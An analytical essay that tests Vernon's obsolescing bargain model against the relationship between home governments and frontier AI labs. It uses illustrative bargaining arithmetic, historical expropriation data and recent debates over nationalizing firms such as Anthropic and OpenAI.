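# Home governments and their own AI firms: how far the obsolescing bargain model applies

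## How the obsolescing bargain works and what it assumes

The obsolescing bargain model is a theory of how a government and a foreign company divide the gains from an investment, and why that division shifts over time. A company gets good terms while it is still deciding whether to invest, and worse ones after it has built something it cannot take away. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, set out the model in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book on American multinationals (firms that own and control operations in more than one country). For more than a decade, the model was the main account of how multinationals deal with foreign governments, although the evidence for it has always been stronger for mines and oil wells than for factories.

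A firm's *home state* is the country where it is headquartered and legally incorporated, and that country's government. A *host state* is a country in which a foreign firm invests, and its government. Vernon wrote the model for host states. When we apply it to a home state and its frontier AI firms (the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States), it matters a good deal which parts of the reasoning depend on the firm being foreign.

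### From the first negotiation to the revised terms

Vernon started from a mismatch between multinationals and states. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000), a review of his three best-known books on the subject, explains that a multinational operates across the world for profit and answers to its shareholders, while a state has economic, cultural and political aims, governs only inside its borders and answers to its citizens. Each has something the other wants, so they make deals, but the friction between them never goes away.

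Economists before Vernon had already treated the foreign firm and the host country as a bilateral monopoly, a market with one seller and one buyer and therefore no going price. *Foreign Direct Investment in Competing Host Countries* (Andersson, 1989) traces how they defined the range of possible deals. Edith Penrose argued in 1959 that the foreign firm should receive just enough profit to induce it to invest. In 1965, Charles Kindleberger took that as the floor and added a ceiling, the scarcity value to the host country of whatever the project supplied. Vernon, and after him Theodore Moran in a 1974 book on copper in Chile, added time and risk. The older accounts describe a fixed range, and Vernon's describes how the deal moves within it over time.

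Before entering a country, the firm has more bargaining power than the host government. It has capital, technology and access to export markets, all of which it can take elsewhere. The host has ore or oil that it cannot yet extract and sell alone. Early oil agreements in the Persian Gulf favored the companies in this way. According to *The Role of Expropriation* (1981), the oil companies alone decided the posted price (the official price of the crude) and the volume of production. The host government set only the tax level, and sometimes the companies largely determined that too.

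Once the firm builds, its investment is sunk. It cannot recover the cost of a mine shaft or a refinery by moving or selling it. Andersson adds that the firm pays first and earns later, while the host receives its benefits early and bears its costs later, when profits flow out of the country. Over time, the firm therefore has more to lose from a quarrel, and the host has less to gain from avoiding one.

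Meanwhile, economic development gives the host country better access to foreign technology and markets, and with them the ability to run such businesses under domestic ownership. This change happens across the whole country, whereas firms sink assets project by project, and the two can proceed at different rates.

Eventually the government reopens the terms. Eden quotes the question that Vernon says hosts ask a firm once it has arrived: "What have you done for me lately?" The government may raise taxes, demand that the firm hire and buy locally, insist on part ownership or, at the extreme, take over the business. Iran was the first oil producer in the Middle East to try a takeover, in 1951, when Mohammed Mossadegh's government nationalized the property of the company now known as BP.

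According to Andersson, a takeover makes economic sense only if the business earns more profit under domestic ownership than the host could have taxed away under foreign ownership. When the foreign owner leaves, the host keeps the ore, trees, buildings and machines but loses the parent company's management, brand names and distribution network abroad. Nationalization is therefore more likely in natural resources, utilities and highly standardized manufacturing than in businesses that depend on advanced technology or the parent's export channels.

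### The arithmetic of a changing split

A small bargaining formula makes the mechanism exact. Let *S* be the joint surplus, the total value that the firm and the state can create together. Let *f* be the firm's outside option, which is what it gets if there is no agreement, and *s* the state's. Two equally skilled bargainers will each insist on at least their outside option and then split the remainder, *S − f − s*, down the middle. The firm ends up with

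*f + (S − f − s)/2 = (S − s + f)/2*

and the state with *(S − f + s)/2*.

Suppose, for illustration, *S* is 100. Before entry, the firm could earn 40 by investing elsewhere, and the state could get 10 from the resource without the firm. After entry, the firm could salvage only 5 by leaving, and the state, having learned the business, could get 30 on its own. Nobody has measured these values for a real project.

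| Stage | *f* | *s* | Firm gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Assets sunk, state has not yet learned | 5 | 10 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| Assets sunk, state has learned | 5 | 30 | 37.5 | 62.5 |

The firm loses half a unit for each unit that its own outside option falls or the state's rises. In this example the firm loses 27.5, of which 17.5 comes from sinking its assets and 10 from the state's learning. A firm whose assets are hard to move but whose skills are hard to copy suffers only the loss from sinking its assets.

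In the last row, the firm ends with 37.5, but it could have had 40 by going elsewhere. A firm that foresaw this would not have invested, and the state would have had 10 instead of 62.5. Under Andersson's condition for investment, a firm likewise invests only if its expected profit after tax, weighted by the chance of escaping nationalization and reduced by the sunk cost, is positive and exceeds what the next-best country offers. The state's freedom to change the terms can therefore hurt it. It may do better by limiting that freedom, for instance through an investment treaty, an agreement between states that lets a foreign investor claim compensation from the host before an international tribunal. It can also offer a subsidy at the outset, and in the example any amount above 2.5 is enough to attract the firm. Generous opening terms may therefore reflect a firm's fear of later changes as well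 as its initial bargaining strength.

Firms' foresight also makes the model hard to test. Andersson cites work by Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz on how the prospect of nationalization can keep investment out of a country that never nationalizes anything, so counting seizures misses the projects that firms never built.

### Five predictions and their assumptions

The model yields five predictions that one can check against events.

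1. Terms favour the firm before it invests.
2. Terms worsen for the firm once it has sunk its assets.
3. A firm that keeps supplying technology the state cannot replicate keeps its terms.
4. Each side's outside options set the split.
5. Foreignness makes the firm a cheap political target and makes its home government its protector.

The first of these assumes that there is a moment of entry, which is easy to miss because it is always true of a foreign investor. Before it enters, the firm owns nothing in the country and can decline to come, but it later owns a great deal there. The bargain has a "before" and an "after" only because of that entry. A firm that was founded in the country and grew there over years may never have negotiated its entry from outside.

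Terms worsen for the firm after entry (prediction 2) only if it can neither move its assets nor sell them for what they cost, the state is free to break its word, and the firm has little left to offer. If the investment comes in instalments and the state wants the next one, the firm regains some of its original bargaining power each time. The political bargaining model, a later revision, starts from this weakness in the original model and treats bargaining between firms and governments as repeated and policy by policy.

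The prediction that technology protects a firm (prediction 3) assumes that the state can neither learn the firm's knowledge nor seize it. Vernon thought that hosts do not always catch up. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, cites a qualification in Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* that a firm regained its initial advantage where its industry's technology grew more demanding or its efficient scale grew larger. Kobrin's example is oil. As drilling moved into deep and difficult waters and extraction became more technical, the companies recovered at least some of the power they had lost on land. Andersson's remark about takeovers explains why the state cannot seize the knowledge. The host cannot reach what is held inside the parent company, which is in another country.

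Outside options set the split (prediction 4) only if the parties are separate. The formula divides a single pool of value between two parties, so whatever goes to the firm is lost to the state. This is roughly right for a foreign firm, whose profits go to shareholders abroad. The host taxes those profits to keep some of the money in the country. But when a firm's shareholders are the state's own voters, or the state's own army uses its products, some of what the firm wins comes back to the government, and the formula no longer describes what the two are dividing.

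The claim about foreignness (prediction 5) assumes two governments and two publics. Foreign owners have no vote in the host country, so a politician who takes their property loses few votes and can give the proceeds to people who do vote. Bucheli and Decker, in *Expropriations of foreign property and political alliances*, compared seven Latin American and African countries and found three kinds of domestic partner in such seizures: organized labour, local business owners, and civil servants or sections of the ruling party. Each group expected a reward. Home states take the owners' side. Well into the twentieth century, Andersson recalls, they sent gunboats and seized customs houses. They later turned to economic retaliation instead, and they also use diplomacy. Oatley (2019), in *The Politics of Multinational Corporations*, observes that they seek international rules limiting what hosts may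 do to their firms, while host countries seek rules confirming their right to control those firms. Scholars disagree about how much this protection matters. The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued in 1975 that foreign investment depends on the backing of a dominant power. His critics replied that the rise and decline of such powers do not fully explain past shifts in policy.

### How the model has fared with host states

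The model has done best in extractive industries, where Vernon first applied it. Kobrin judged the evidence strong that bargaining power determines the outcome there and that the terms change as power passes to the host. His own study covered 563 manufacturing subsidiaries of American firms in forty-nine developing countries. Bargaining power still explained the results, but he found none of the built-in decline in the firm's position that occurs in oil and copper. Power may shift to the host where the technology is mature and the subsidiary is only loosely tied into the parent's global production. Where technology keeps changing and integration spreads, the bargain obsolesces very slowly, and the firm may even gain power. A third of the observations came from Brazil and Mexico, which might have skewed the results, but the main findings held when Kobrin accounted for those two countries separately.

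That is good support for the prediction about technology but rather poor support for any general law of worsening terms. It also compares different firms and countries, whereas the model concerns what happens to the same firm over time. Sushil Vachani came closer to testing that in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory* (1995). He followed individual foreign manufacturers in India over the fifteen years after the country passed restrictive legislation, and used nine variables to explain how much of its subsidiary a foreign parent owned and what proportion of its earlier stake it kept. He also measured the benefits that firms received from the government in exchange for giving up equity, which earlier studies had left out.

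The bargain did obsolesce in India. A restrictive law would be expected to reduce foreign ownership somewhat whether or not Vernon's model holds, so the differences among firms are more informative than the trend. Some factors that earlier research had linked to a high level of ownership mattered less for keeping it, or had a different effect. This fits the idea that bargaining after entry differs from bargaining before it. American companies also kept a smaller share of their foreign ownership than British and other European companies did. All of them were foreign in India, so foreignness alone cannot explain the gap, and a test of prediction 5 has to account for a firm's home country.

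Tax figures give some support to the idea that bargaining power depends on outside options. Andersson reasoned that a host country is in a strong position when firms compete for access to its protected home market, and in a weak one when countries compete to attract firms that want a cheap site for exports. He used industry to sort American manufacturing affiliates in developing countries into these two groups. In 1977 those serving local markets paid 50.5 per cent of their pre-tax income in foreign income tax, compared with 35.4 per cent for the exporters. He called the sorting method very rough, but the gap is large and in the direction he predicted.

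The strongest evidence against the model comes from nationalization, the outcome it was best known for explaining. If hosts grow steadily more capable and assets stay sunk, as the model assumes, seizures should continue. Governments in developing countries nationalized foreign property at a rising rate through the early 1970s, and Vernon's readers expected more of the same. As late as 1980 Jodice, in *Sources of change in Third World regimes for foreign direct investment, 1968-1976*, concluded from recent data that the assertion of national control would continue to be an important part of the business environment. By then seizures had already fallen. Andersson counts them in "acts", each covering any number of firms seized in one industry, in one country, in one year, so 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka could count once. His counts peak in 1975, drop to an average of 16 acts a year in 1977 to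 1979, and settle at 2.5 a year in the first half of the 1980s, the lowest level since his series began in 1960.

Andersson went through seven explanations that others had offered for the decline in expropriation. The best mines and oil fields may already have been in state hands, falling commodity prices may have left less profit to capture, or firms may have stopped building vulnerable projects. Firms may also have protected themselves, for example by making a subsidiary useless without its parent. Governments may have changed their minds about expropriation or needed foreign capital more. The seventh explanation is that governments had become skilled enough to get their money through taxes and regulation and no longer needed to seize anything, which would mean the model still held.

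He rejected that explanation, and his reasons are only partly convincing. Between 1977 and 1982 the proportion of American affiliates reporting performance requirements, such as a duty to export a minimum amount or employ local staff, fell from 11 to 9 per cent, while the proportion receiving investment incentives rose from 11.9 to 15 per cent. Hosts were evidently courting investors. He also noted that their tax revenue from these firms hardly grew in real terms. But the model concerns shares, and the share of pre-tax income going to foreign income tax rose over the same period from 35.4 to 41.4 per cent for exporters and from 50.5 to 64.7 per cent for firms serving local markets. Among local-market firms, the tax share fell to 30.5 per cent in Asia but rose to 95.7 per cent in Latin America, a figure so high that loss-making affiliates probably reduced the income total. The rise in Latin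 America can fairly be read as quiet obsolescence through the tax system, but that reading is wrong for Asia.

Andersson proposed that hosts' decisions depend on one another, so the market for investment can settle at either many nationalizations or few. If a government keeps seizing property after its neighbours have stopped, investors have better places to go, which means a higher *f* before entry. The simple account of one firm and one state leaves out this competition among hosts, which works in the firm's favour.

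Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, doubted that bargaining had driven the seizures. Of the more than 300 governments that held office in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985, 28 carried out 374 of the 598 acts of expropriation. Most of the 28 had come to power by force or after a colonial past, and Kennedy read their seizures as political reactions against dependence on foreigners. He compared Salvador Allende's government in Chile with those of Perón in Argentina, Goulart in Brazil and Paz in Bolivia. All four leaders were drawn to state ownership, but only Allende seized foreign firms across the whole economy, and only in Chile did foreign companies still dominate a vital industry, copper. Iran is harder for bargaining theory to explain. It was unusually good at regulating multinationals and so had the least need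 to expel them, yet its revolutionary government took their property wholesale in 1979 and 1980.

Kennedy's comparison does not rule bargaining out, because it covers only four Latin American governments and because an industry that foreigners dominate is often also the one with the most profit to capture. But it does suggest that the factor in prediction 5 mattered more in the 1970s than the formula with *S*, *f* and *s* allows for, since that formula has no term for resentment.

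Kennedy warned in 1992 that expropriations could return if foreign firms regained control of sensitive industries. Minor (1994), whose data ran to 1992, expected the opposite because many developing countries were by then protecting foreign investors and selling off state companies. Minor's prediction looked right for the rest of the decade, but Bucheli and Decker record another wave of expropriations in the early twenty-first century.

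In his last book, *In the Hurricane's Eye* (1998), Vernon argued that new tensions were arising between multinationals and their rich home countries. Eden noticed that the governments of those countries were now asking more of the firms within their borders, much as host governments once had, and that the old bargain seemed to be reappearing, this time with home governments.

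## The case that home governments hold even stronger leverage

Eden saw rich home countries beginning to make demands on their own firms. A home government has every power over such a firm that a host state has over a foreign one. It can tax and regulate the company, tell it whom to hire and, given a suitable law, take it over. It also governs the country where the company has its headquarters, its charter and most of its senior staff. On this view, the obsolescing bargain model applies more strongly to home states than to the host states Vernon had in mind, because a host's power stops at its border and the parent company is outside it.

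### What jurisdiction adds

The border matters most for knowledge, which a host government could not seize because the parent company kept it abroad. A frontier AI firm keeps its expertise at home, in its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever holds them can run it), its training methods and its researchers. The home government's courts and officials can reach all of these, at least in theory.

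In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of such a lab, describes six levers a determined government could pull. It could move chips, electricity and data centers from one lab to another, and make a lab hand over data sets, weights and training routines. It could offer subsidies and loan guarantees, or write permits, tariffs and environmental rules to favor cooperative labs. It could also gain control of a lab's board, and use visas and security clearances to steer researchers toward the labs it prefers.

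A host state can do some of this to a local subsidiary, but it has no such power over the parent company's board. In a scenario jhallard sketches, investigations and threats of nationalization lower a lab's valuation until it needs a bailout, the home government asks for board seats in return, and the new board replaces the chief executive. Control over visas also gives a home government more leverage, because a meaningful share of the staff at American labs hold work visas that officials can renew quickly or slowly.

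Home governments also control what leaves the country. A mining company in a dispute with one host could still sell copper from its mines in other countries, but an export-control directive, such as the one the US Commerce Department issued in June 2026, can require a license before a named AI product reaches any foreign person. The mining company could also ask its home government for help against the host, an option that a firm in a dispute with its own home government lacks.

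### The example without an exit

The bargaining formula, in which the firm gets *(S − s + f)/2*, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a firm cannot move its founders, staff and data centers out of one country. Its outside option, *f*, is then 5 from the start, whereas the foreign investor's reached 5 only after it had built its plant. The other numbers are unchanged, and all of them are still only illustrative.

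| Case | *f* | *s* | Firm gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investor before entry | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Home firm at the start | 5 | 10 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| Either firm once the state has learned | 5 | 30 | 37.5 | 62.5 |

The home firm starts 17.5 below the foreign investor, and the state has the larger share from the beginning. But both firms end with the same terms, so the home firm's terms worsen by only 10, compared with 27.5 for the foreign investor. All of that 10 comes from the state learning to do without the firm. If the firm stays so far ahead that the state never learns to do so, *s* remains at 10 and the terms do not worsen.

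This result weakens the case for applying the model more strongly to home states. The more completely a government controls its firms, the less their terms can change after they invest. Even if the argument about jurisdiction is right, the worsening of terms after the firm sinks its assets (Prediction 2) is nearly two thirds smaller in the example. Prediction 1, that terms favor the firm before it invests, fails outright. The jurisdiction argument instead predicts that home firms get worse terms than comparable foreign firms from the outset.

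If the government can punish a firm that refuses its terms, the firm's outside option may fall below zero, which could reduce its share further. With *f* at −15 and *s* still at 10, the firm gets 37.5 at once. A home government might therefore use threats to reach the split that a host state could reach only after learning the business.

Unlike the foreign investor, a home firm that could get only 5 elsewhere will accept 37.5, and its government does not have to promise it anything. But its investors can still put their next billion into something else. The Hindustan Times opinion column *AI wars* describes their bets on superintelligence as potentially lose-lose, because they lose their money if the labs fail, and Washington may insist on monopolizing what the labs built if they succeed. A home government that wants its labs to keep spending therefore has some reason to limit its demands.

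### Who expects the state to take control

The best-known forecast that Washington would use these powers is a long 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed its own program to build artificial general intelligence, like the Manhattan Project. He expected them to decide that it did. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) drew on his account and a similar one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a scenario they call the US National Project. They considered such a project unacceptably dangerous, but they had also seen no credible account of how light regulation could last, since they expected governments to step in as AI became important to armies and economies.

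US officials have begun to raise the possibility of government control of AI firms, as Aschenbrenner predicted. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to obtain Anthropic's technology on the Pentagon's terms. But The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, which discusses Blackburn's bill, judged that the United States was not close to formal nationalization.

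The Cairo Review expects gradual escalation instead. The first step is visibility, in which labs report on their models, computing clusters and security incidents and let officials run tests. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 partly did this by creating a voluntary 30-day channel for government access to models before release, without requiring a license. The next step is conditional permission, which gives officials a say over who may use a model and whether the developer may release its weights. Then comes operational integration, in which labs develop classified systems, depend on defense contracts and give the government priority access to their computing capacity. Outright takeover becomes a serious option only if these steps are not enough or a crisis occurs. The most likely result resembles the defense industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority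 in an emergency.

In their *Atlantic* article *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, Wong and Shroff also describe "soft nationalization" as already under way, through board appointments, military contracts and federal officials working inside the labs. They report that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have publicly discussed the possibility that the government will treat AI as a regulated utility.

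Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose a version of the utility idea in case the companies collapse financially. They would split each company in two. Public laboratories under congressional oversight would take over the research and product work, and something like a local power or water utility would run the computing at regulated prices. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants a takeover because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that its wealthy owners should not control. Neither proposal is much of a guide to what a government will do. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, does predict nationalization. According to Fortune (2026), he had been warning other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", and he complained about companies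 that blame AI for layoffs.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks seizure is unlikely in most democracies but says nationalization has already begun. He counts equity stakes, subsidies, procurement dependence and export controls as forms of nationalization. That definition is too broad, because it covers governments that help a firm as well as those that command it, and a subsidy alone strengthens the firm's bargaining position.

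More useful for testing the model are the events that these writers expect to bring on tighter control. The Cairo Review names four for the United States:

- a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology
- a training run or release that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

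The Review described Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities, as an early case of the danger threshold. Wong and Shroff also trace much of the alarm in Washington to Mythos. The Review's list for Beijing is similar to the American one but adds the case of a lab that becomes indispensable while resisting state guidance.

None of these triggers is a sunk asset, the source of the state's power in Vernon's account. These writers expect the state to act because AI has become more dangerous or more useful. In the formula, military dependence even raises the firm's share, because an army that cannot do without a model has a lower *s*. The Cairo Review expects the government to respond to its dependence by demanding assured access and the right to override the company. That is plausible, but the government would be using authority it had all along, with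 a stronger motive and a weaker outside option. State control could grow as these forecasts describe without any bargain having obsolesced.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that alters the balance of state power ends up under government authority, and that AI is going the same way. He also describes a mechanism that would raise *s*. When a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can run its own copy without depending on the vendor's policies, finances or staff. The government then has an outside option without having to seize anything.

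Grogan's general law is hard to accept because so much depends on which technologies one counts. According to The Cairo Review, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objects to comparing his company's chips with atomic bombs when people use them for video games, logistics and medical imaging. Grogan also assumes that open models have caught up with the leading labs, but Schneier and Sanders, who are skeptical of the labs' business, put open and Chinese models a few months behind.

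### A bargain with no moment of entry

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set up their companies in the United States under laws that applied to everyone. Unlike Vernon's investors, who entered a host country from outside, they did not have to negotiate permission to enter. If there was no original bargain, there is nothing to become obsolete, and the home firm's opening share of 47.5 is the result of a negotiation that did not take place.

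One possible reply is that firms also rely on terms they never negotiated. The labs signed contracts for billions of dollars of computing power under existing American law, and they cannot easily undo those commitments if Congress or the president changes the rules. Their position therefore changes once they commit, as the obsolescing bargain model requires. However, a foreign investor got good early terms because it could have gone elsewhere, while the labs' early terms may have been good simply because AI did not yet matter much to the government. If the rules tighten once AI matters more, that alone does not show that bargaining power has shifted.

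A lab's entry into the government's computer systems is a better candidate for the missing moment. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic had already integrated its Claude models into classified systems when the Pentagon contested the company's two limits, on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The firm entered on stated terms and the government later tried to change them, which is the order Vernon described. But here too, it is doubtful that entry caused the attempted change. Integrating Claude made the government more dependent on Anthropic, which by the formula's logic should have improved the firm's terms. A dispute over what one customer may do with a product is also much narrower than a bargain over whether a company may operate in a country.

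### When force destroys what the state wants

Legal authority gives a government little leverage if using it ruins the thing it wants. jhallard argues that this is true of frontier labs today. The Defense Production Act was developed around steel and ships, and a government can redirect a steel mill because people know how to make steel. Nobody has a reliable way to make a leading AI model. The labs rely on a small number of researchers whose knowledge is partly unwritten. Many of them are already rich, and without non-compete agreements in California they can join a competitor at will. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but, by jhallard's account, still had not returned to the top group of American labs.

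To show where coercion might lead, jhallard imagines the government pressing Anthropic step by step. Officials compel access to an existing model, which falls behind its competitors within a quarter. They then demand a new version that will not refuse military requests. The company eventually delivers it, but three or four senior researchers leave, and teams reorganize around the gaps. Investors mark the company down, and it struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats and more classified work, which slows it further, and the government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

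A threat changes the terms only to the extent that it would hurt the firm more than the government. In the earlier example, a penalty of 20 cut the firm's outside option from 5 to −15 and its share from 47.5 to 37.5. If carrying out the threat would also lower the state's outside option, *s*, from 10 to −10, the firm's share returns to 47.5.

Seizure is similarly limited, because the state already gets 52.5 by bargaining and would gain from taking the whole lab only if the lab were still worth more than 52.5 in government hands. Wong and Shroff note that the Constitution requires compensation for seized property. If that meant paying the owners the 47.5 they would otherwise have received, the state would gain only if the lab became worth more than 100, its full value before the seizure.

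China's behavior fits the objection. Its government has far more coercive power over private companies than Washington does, but The Cairo Review finds that it steers AI labs through registration rules, procurement and access to computing power. A takeover could drive away researchers and slow the work that Beijing wants done. The same evidence shows that a government can get a good deal of cooperation without seizing anything.

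The financial part of jhallard's scenario is less convincing. In it, a public fight with the executive branch and a few prominent resignations are enough to frighten investors. But according to Schneier and Sanders, Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026, about four months after the Pentagon dispute, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. This suggests that a lab can withstand more pressure than the scenario allows, and so that a government can apply more before damaging what it wants from the lab. It doesn't show what would happen if officials forced a lab to retrain a model or replaced its board.

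jhallard also supplies the best reply to the objection, which is that the researchers' leverage may not last. The labs are trying to automate their own research and engineering. If they succeed, they will have fewer people whose departure could hurt them, and a small group of executives will make more of the decisions. Governments know how to put pressure on executives, through board seats, regulation and personal liability. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under coercion, but one with 15 executives and largely automated research would look much like a defense contractor. A government could simply wait, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience".

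In the formula, carrying out a threat would then harm the state less with each passing year, so the same threat would win it better terms. The home firm's position would worsen over time after all, but because its staff had less leverage from threatening to walk out, rather than because it had sunk more assets. Nobody knows how quickly this will happen, or whether automation will ever replace the few dozen people whose judgment matters most. Waiting also takes restraint, and jhallard thinks political incentives push the government to act now.

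## The case that a home government and its firms are not opposed bargainers

A government that coerces its own AI labs damages companies it also wants to succeed. The bargaining formula leaves this out because it treats any gain for the firm as a loss to the state. On this view, the obsolescing bargain model fails for a government and its own firms because they are not separate parties.

### When the state gains from the firm's success

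Let *a* be the weight the government gives to the firm's payoff relative to its own. If *a* is 0, the government cares only about its own share, as in Vernon's model. If *a* is 0.2, the government values a unit of payoff to the firm a fifth as much as a unit to itself. The same weight applies if talks break down, since a government that wants the firm to do well also cares how it does without a deal.

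The rule for splitting the surplus must then be slightly more general. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two equally skilled bargainers settle on the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, where each side's gain is what it gets beyond its outside option. When *a* is 0, this rule gives the even split of the original formula.

Write *F* for the firm's share. The firm gains *F − f*. The state keeps *S − F* and values the firm's share at *aF*, but by agreeing it gives up *s + af*. Its gain is therefore *S − (1 − a)F − s − af*, and the product of the two gains is largest when

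*F = (S − s + (1 − 2a)f) / (2(1 − a))*

In the earlier example, where *S* is 100, *f* is 5 and *s* is 30, the home firm got 37.5 once the state had learned to do without it. If *a* is 0.2, the firm gets 73/1.6, or about 45.6. The state concedes more because handing over a unit now leaves it only 0.8 of a unit worse off. Nobody has measured *a* for a real government.

| Weight *a* | Firm gets at the start (*s* = 10) | Firm gets once the state has learned (*s* = 30) | Fall |
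|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 58.1 | 45.6 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 70 | 20 |

These numbers support only part of the view. Shared interests raise the firm's share at both stages, but its terms still worsen as the state learns. The firm's share falls by more in absolute terms than it would without shared interests, because the state must take 1.25 units from the firm to become one unit better off. In both cases, the fall is a little over a fifth of the opening share.

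The firm's outside option matters less when the government cares about the firm. A better alternative strengthens the firm's position, but it also makes a breakdown less painful for the government. With *a* at 0.2, each extra unit of *f* adds 0.375 to the firm's share instead of 0.5. With *a* at 0.5, the two effects cancel and *f* has no influence. Government threats are weaker for the same reason. The penalty of 20 that earlier reduced the firm's share by 10 now reduces it by only 7.5. Prediction 4, that outside options set the split, therefore becomes weaker for the firm's option and stronger for the state's.

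A government probably would not keep valuing the firm's payoff if the firm left the country. But this makes little difference in the example, where the firm gets 46.25 instead of 45.6 if the weight on its payoff applies only when the two sides agree.

### When the government needs the investment

A government may also accommodate firms because it depends on them. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, made this argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, business executives decide how many people to employ and what to build. Voters hold officials responsible for the results, but officials cannot order companies to invest, so they have to offer inducements. This gives business what Lindblom called a privileged position.

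The sociologist Fred Block reached a similar conclusion in "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule", also from 1977. Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Doesn’t Rule* (2021) considers it perhaps the clearest statement of the structural approach. Block observed that officials need tax revenue and public support, and lose both when businesses stop investing. Businesses don't have to coordinate for this to happen, since each can cut its spending for its own reasons, and officials learn to avoid policies that frighten them. Political scientists call this the structural power of business, meaning the influence firms have, without any lobbying, because governments depend on their investment.

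Estimates of how much of this power AI companies have depend on how investment is counted. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 per cent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). The 92 per cent figure does not subtract imported equipment, and the category includes photocopiers and medical instruments as well as servers.

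AI's estimated contribution to US economic growth depends heavily on which investment is counted. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, found that broadly defined technology investment accounted for 50 per cent of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Computers and software alone accounted for 44 per cent, or 36 per cent after he subtracted net imports. He settled on about a third as AI's contribution.

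Economists at the Federal Reserve found nearly the same fraction for the first quarter. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) added up spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjusted the total for trade. They estimated that AI contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 per cent growth, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

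AI investment's contribution to growth varies a good deal from quarter to quarter. The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) reported that in the third quarter of 2026 the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, the fastest in three years, and business spending on equipment rose at a rate of 21.8 per cent. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that AI-related investment and AI-related imports were about equal in size, so they roughly cancelled out in the growth accounts. That comparison omits the construction of data centers and power stations, which employs people in the United States.

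None of these figures measures what the government would lose if AI investment stopped. Some of the workers and money would go to other projects. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* describes builders who cannot find construction workers and reports that investment in structures other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025. But a crash in AI shares would also reduce consumer spending. By Knightley's rough estimate, gains in household wealth since the release of ChatGPT add about $144 billion a year to that spending.

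In November 2025, President Trump said that AI investment made the American economy the "hottest" in the world and warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow it down, according to the news site Mugglehead. This fits Lindblom's argument, although a president who already disliked regulation might have said the same.

The figures are decent evidence that AI firms have power over Washington, but not that the two are partners. Dependence on investment, like military dependence, lowers *s*, which raises the firm's share even if the government gives no weight to the firm's payoff.

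This power also belongs more to the industry than to any single lab. Much of the spending comes from large technology companies such as Amazon. If officials punish one lab, its customers can buy from another, and total investment may hardly change. A government can therefore be harsh with one company while courting the rest, as long as investors do not conclude that their own company will be next.

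Block also thought that business lost much of its power over governments in wars and deep depressions, when officials were freer to act without business confidence. If so, a geopolitical shock of the kind The Cairo Review lists as a trigger for state control would weaken the firms' structural power just when the government had most reason to override them.

### How companies shape what the government wants

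The formula takes the government's aims as given. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that American AI companies have tried to influence those aims. Abiri, a law professor, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Much of his evidence comes from letters the companies sent in March 2025, after the government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan.

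OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It said that state-level AI rules could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google also cited security when it asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony contained an earlier version of this argument, calling American technology companies a key national asset and warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

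If officials accept such arguments, *a* goes up. They begin to count a company's growth as a gain for the country, and the company gets better terms without offering anything new or finding another place to operate.

Abiri shows that companies and officials make the same case, but it is harder to tell who persuaded whom. Trump had ordered a plan to strengthen American dominance in AI about six weeks before the companies wrote, and Google quoted that goal approvingly in its letter. Companies that want something from a government have good reason to use its vocabulary. Zuckerberg's notes are better evidence that firms promoted the idea themselves, because he prepared them seven years earlier.

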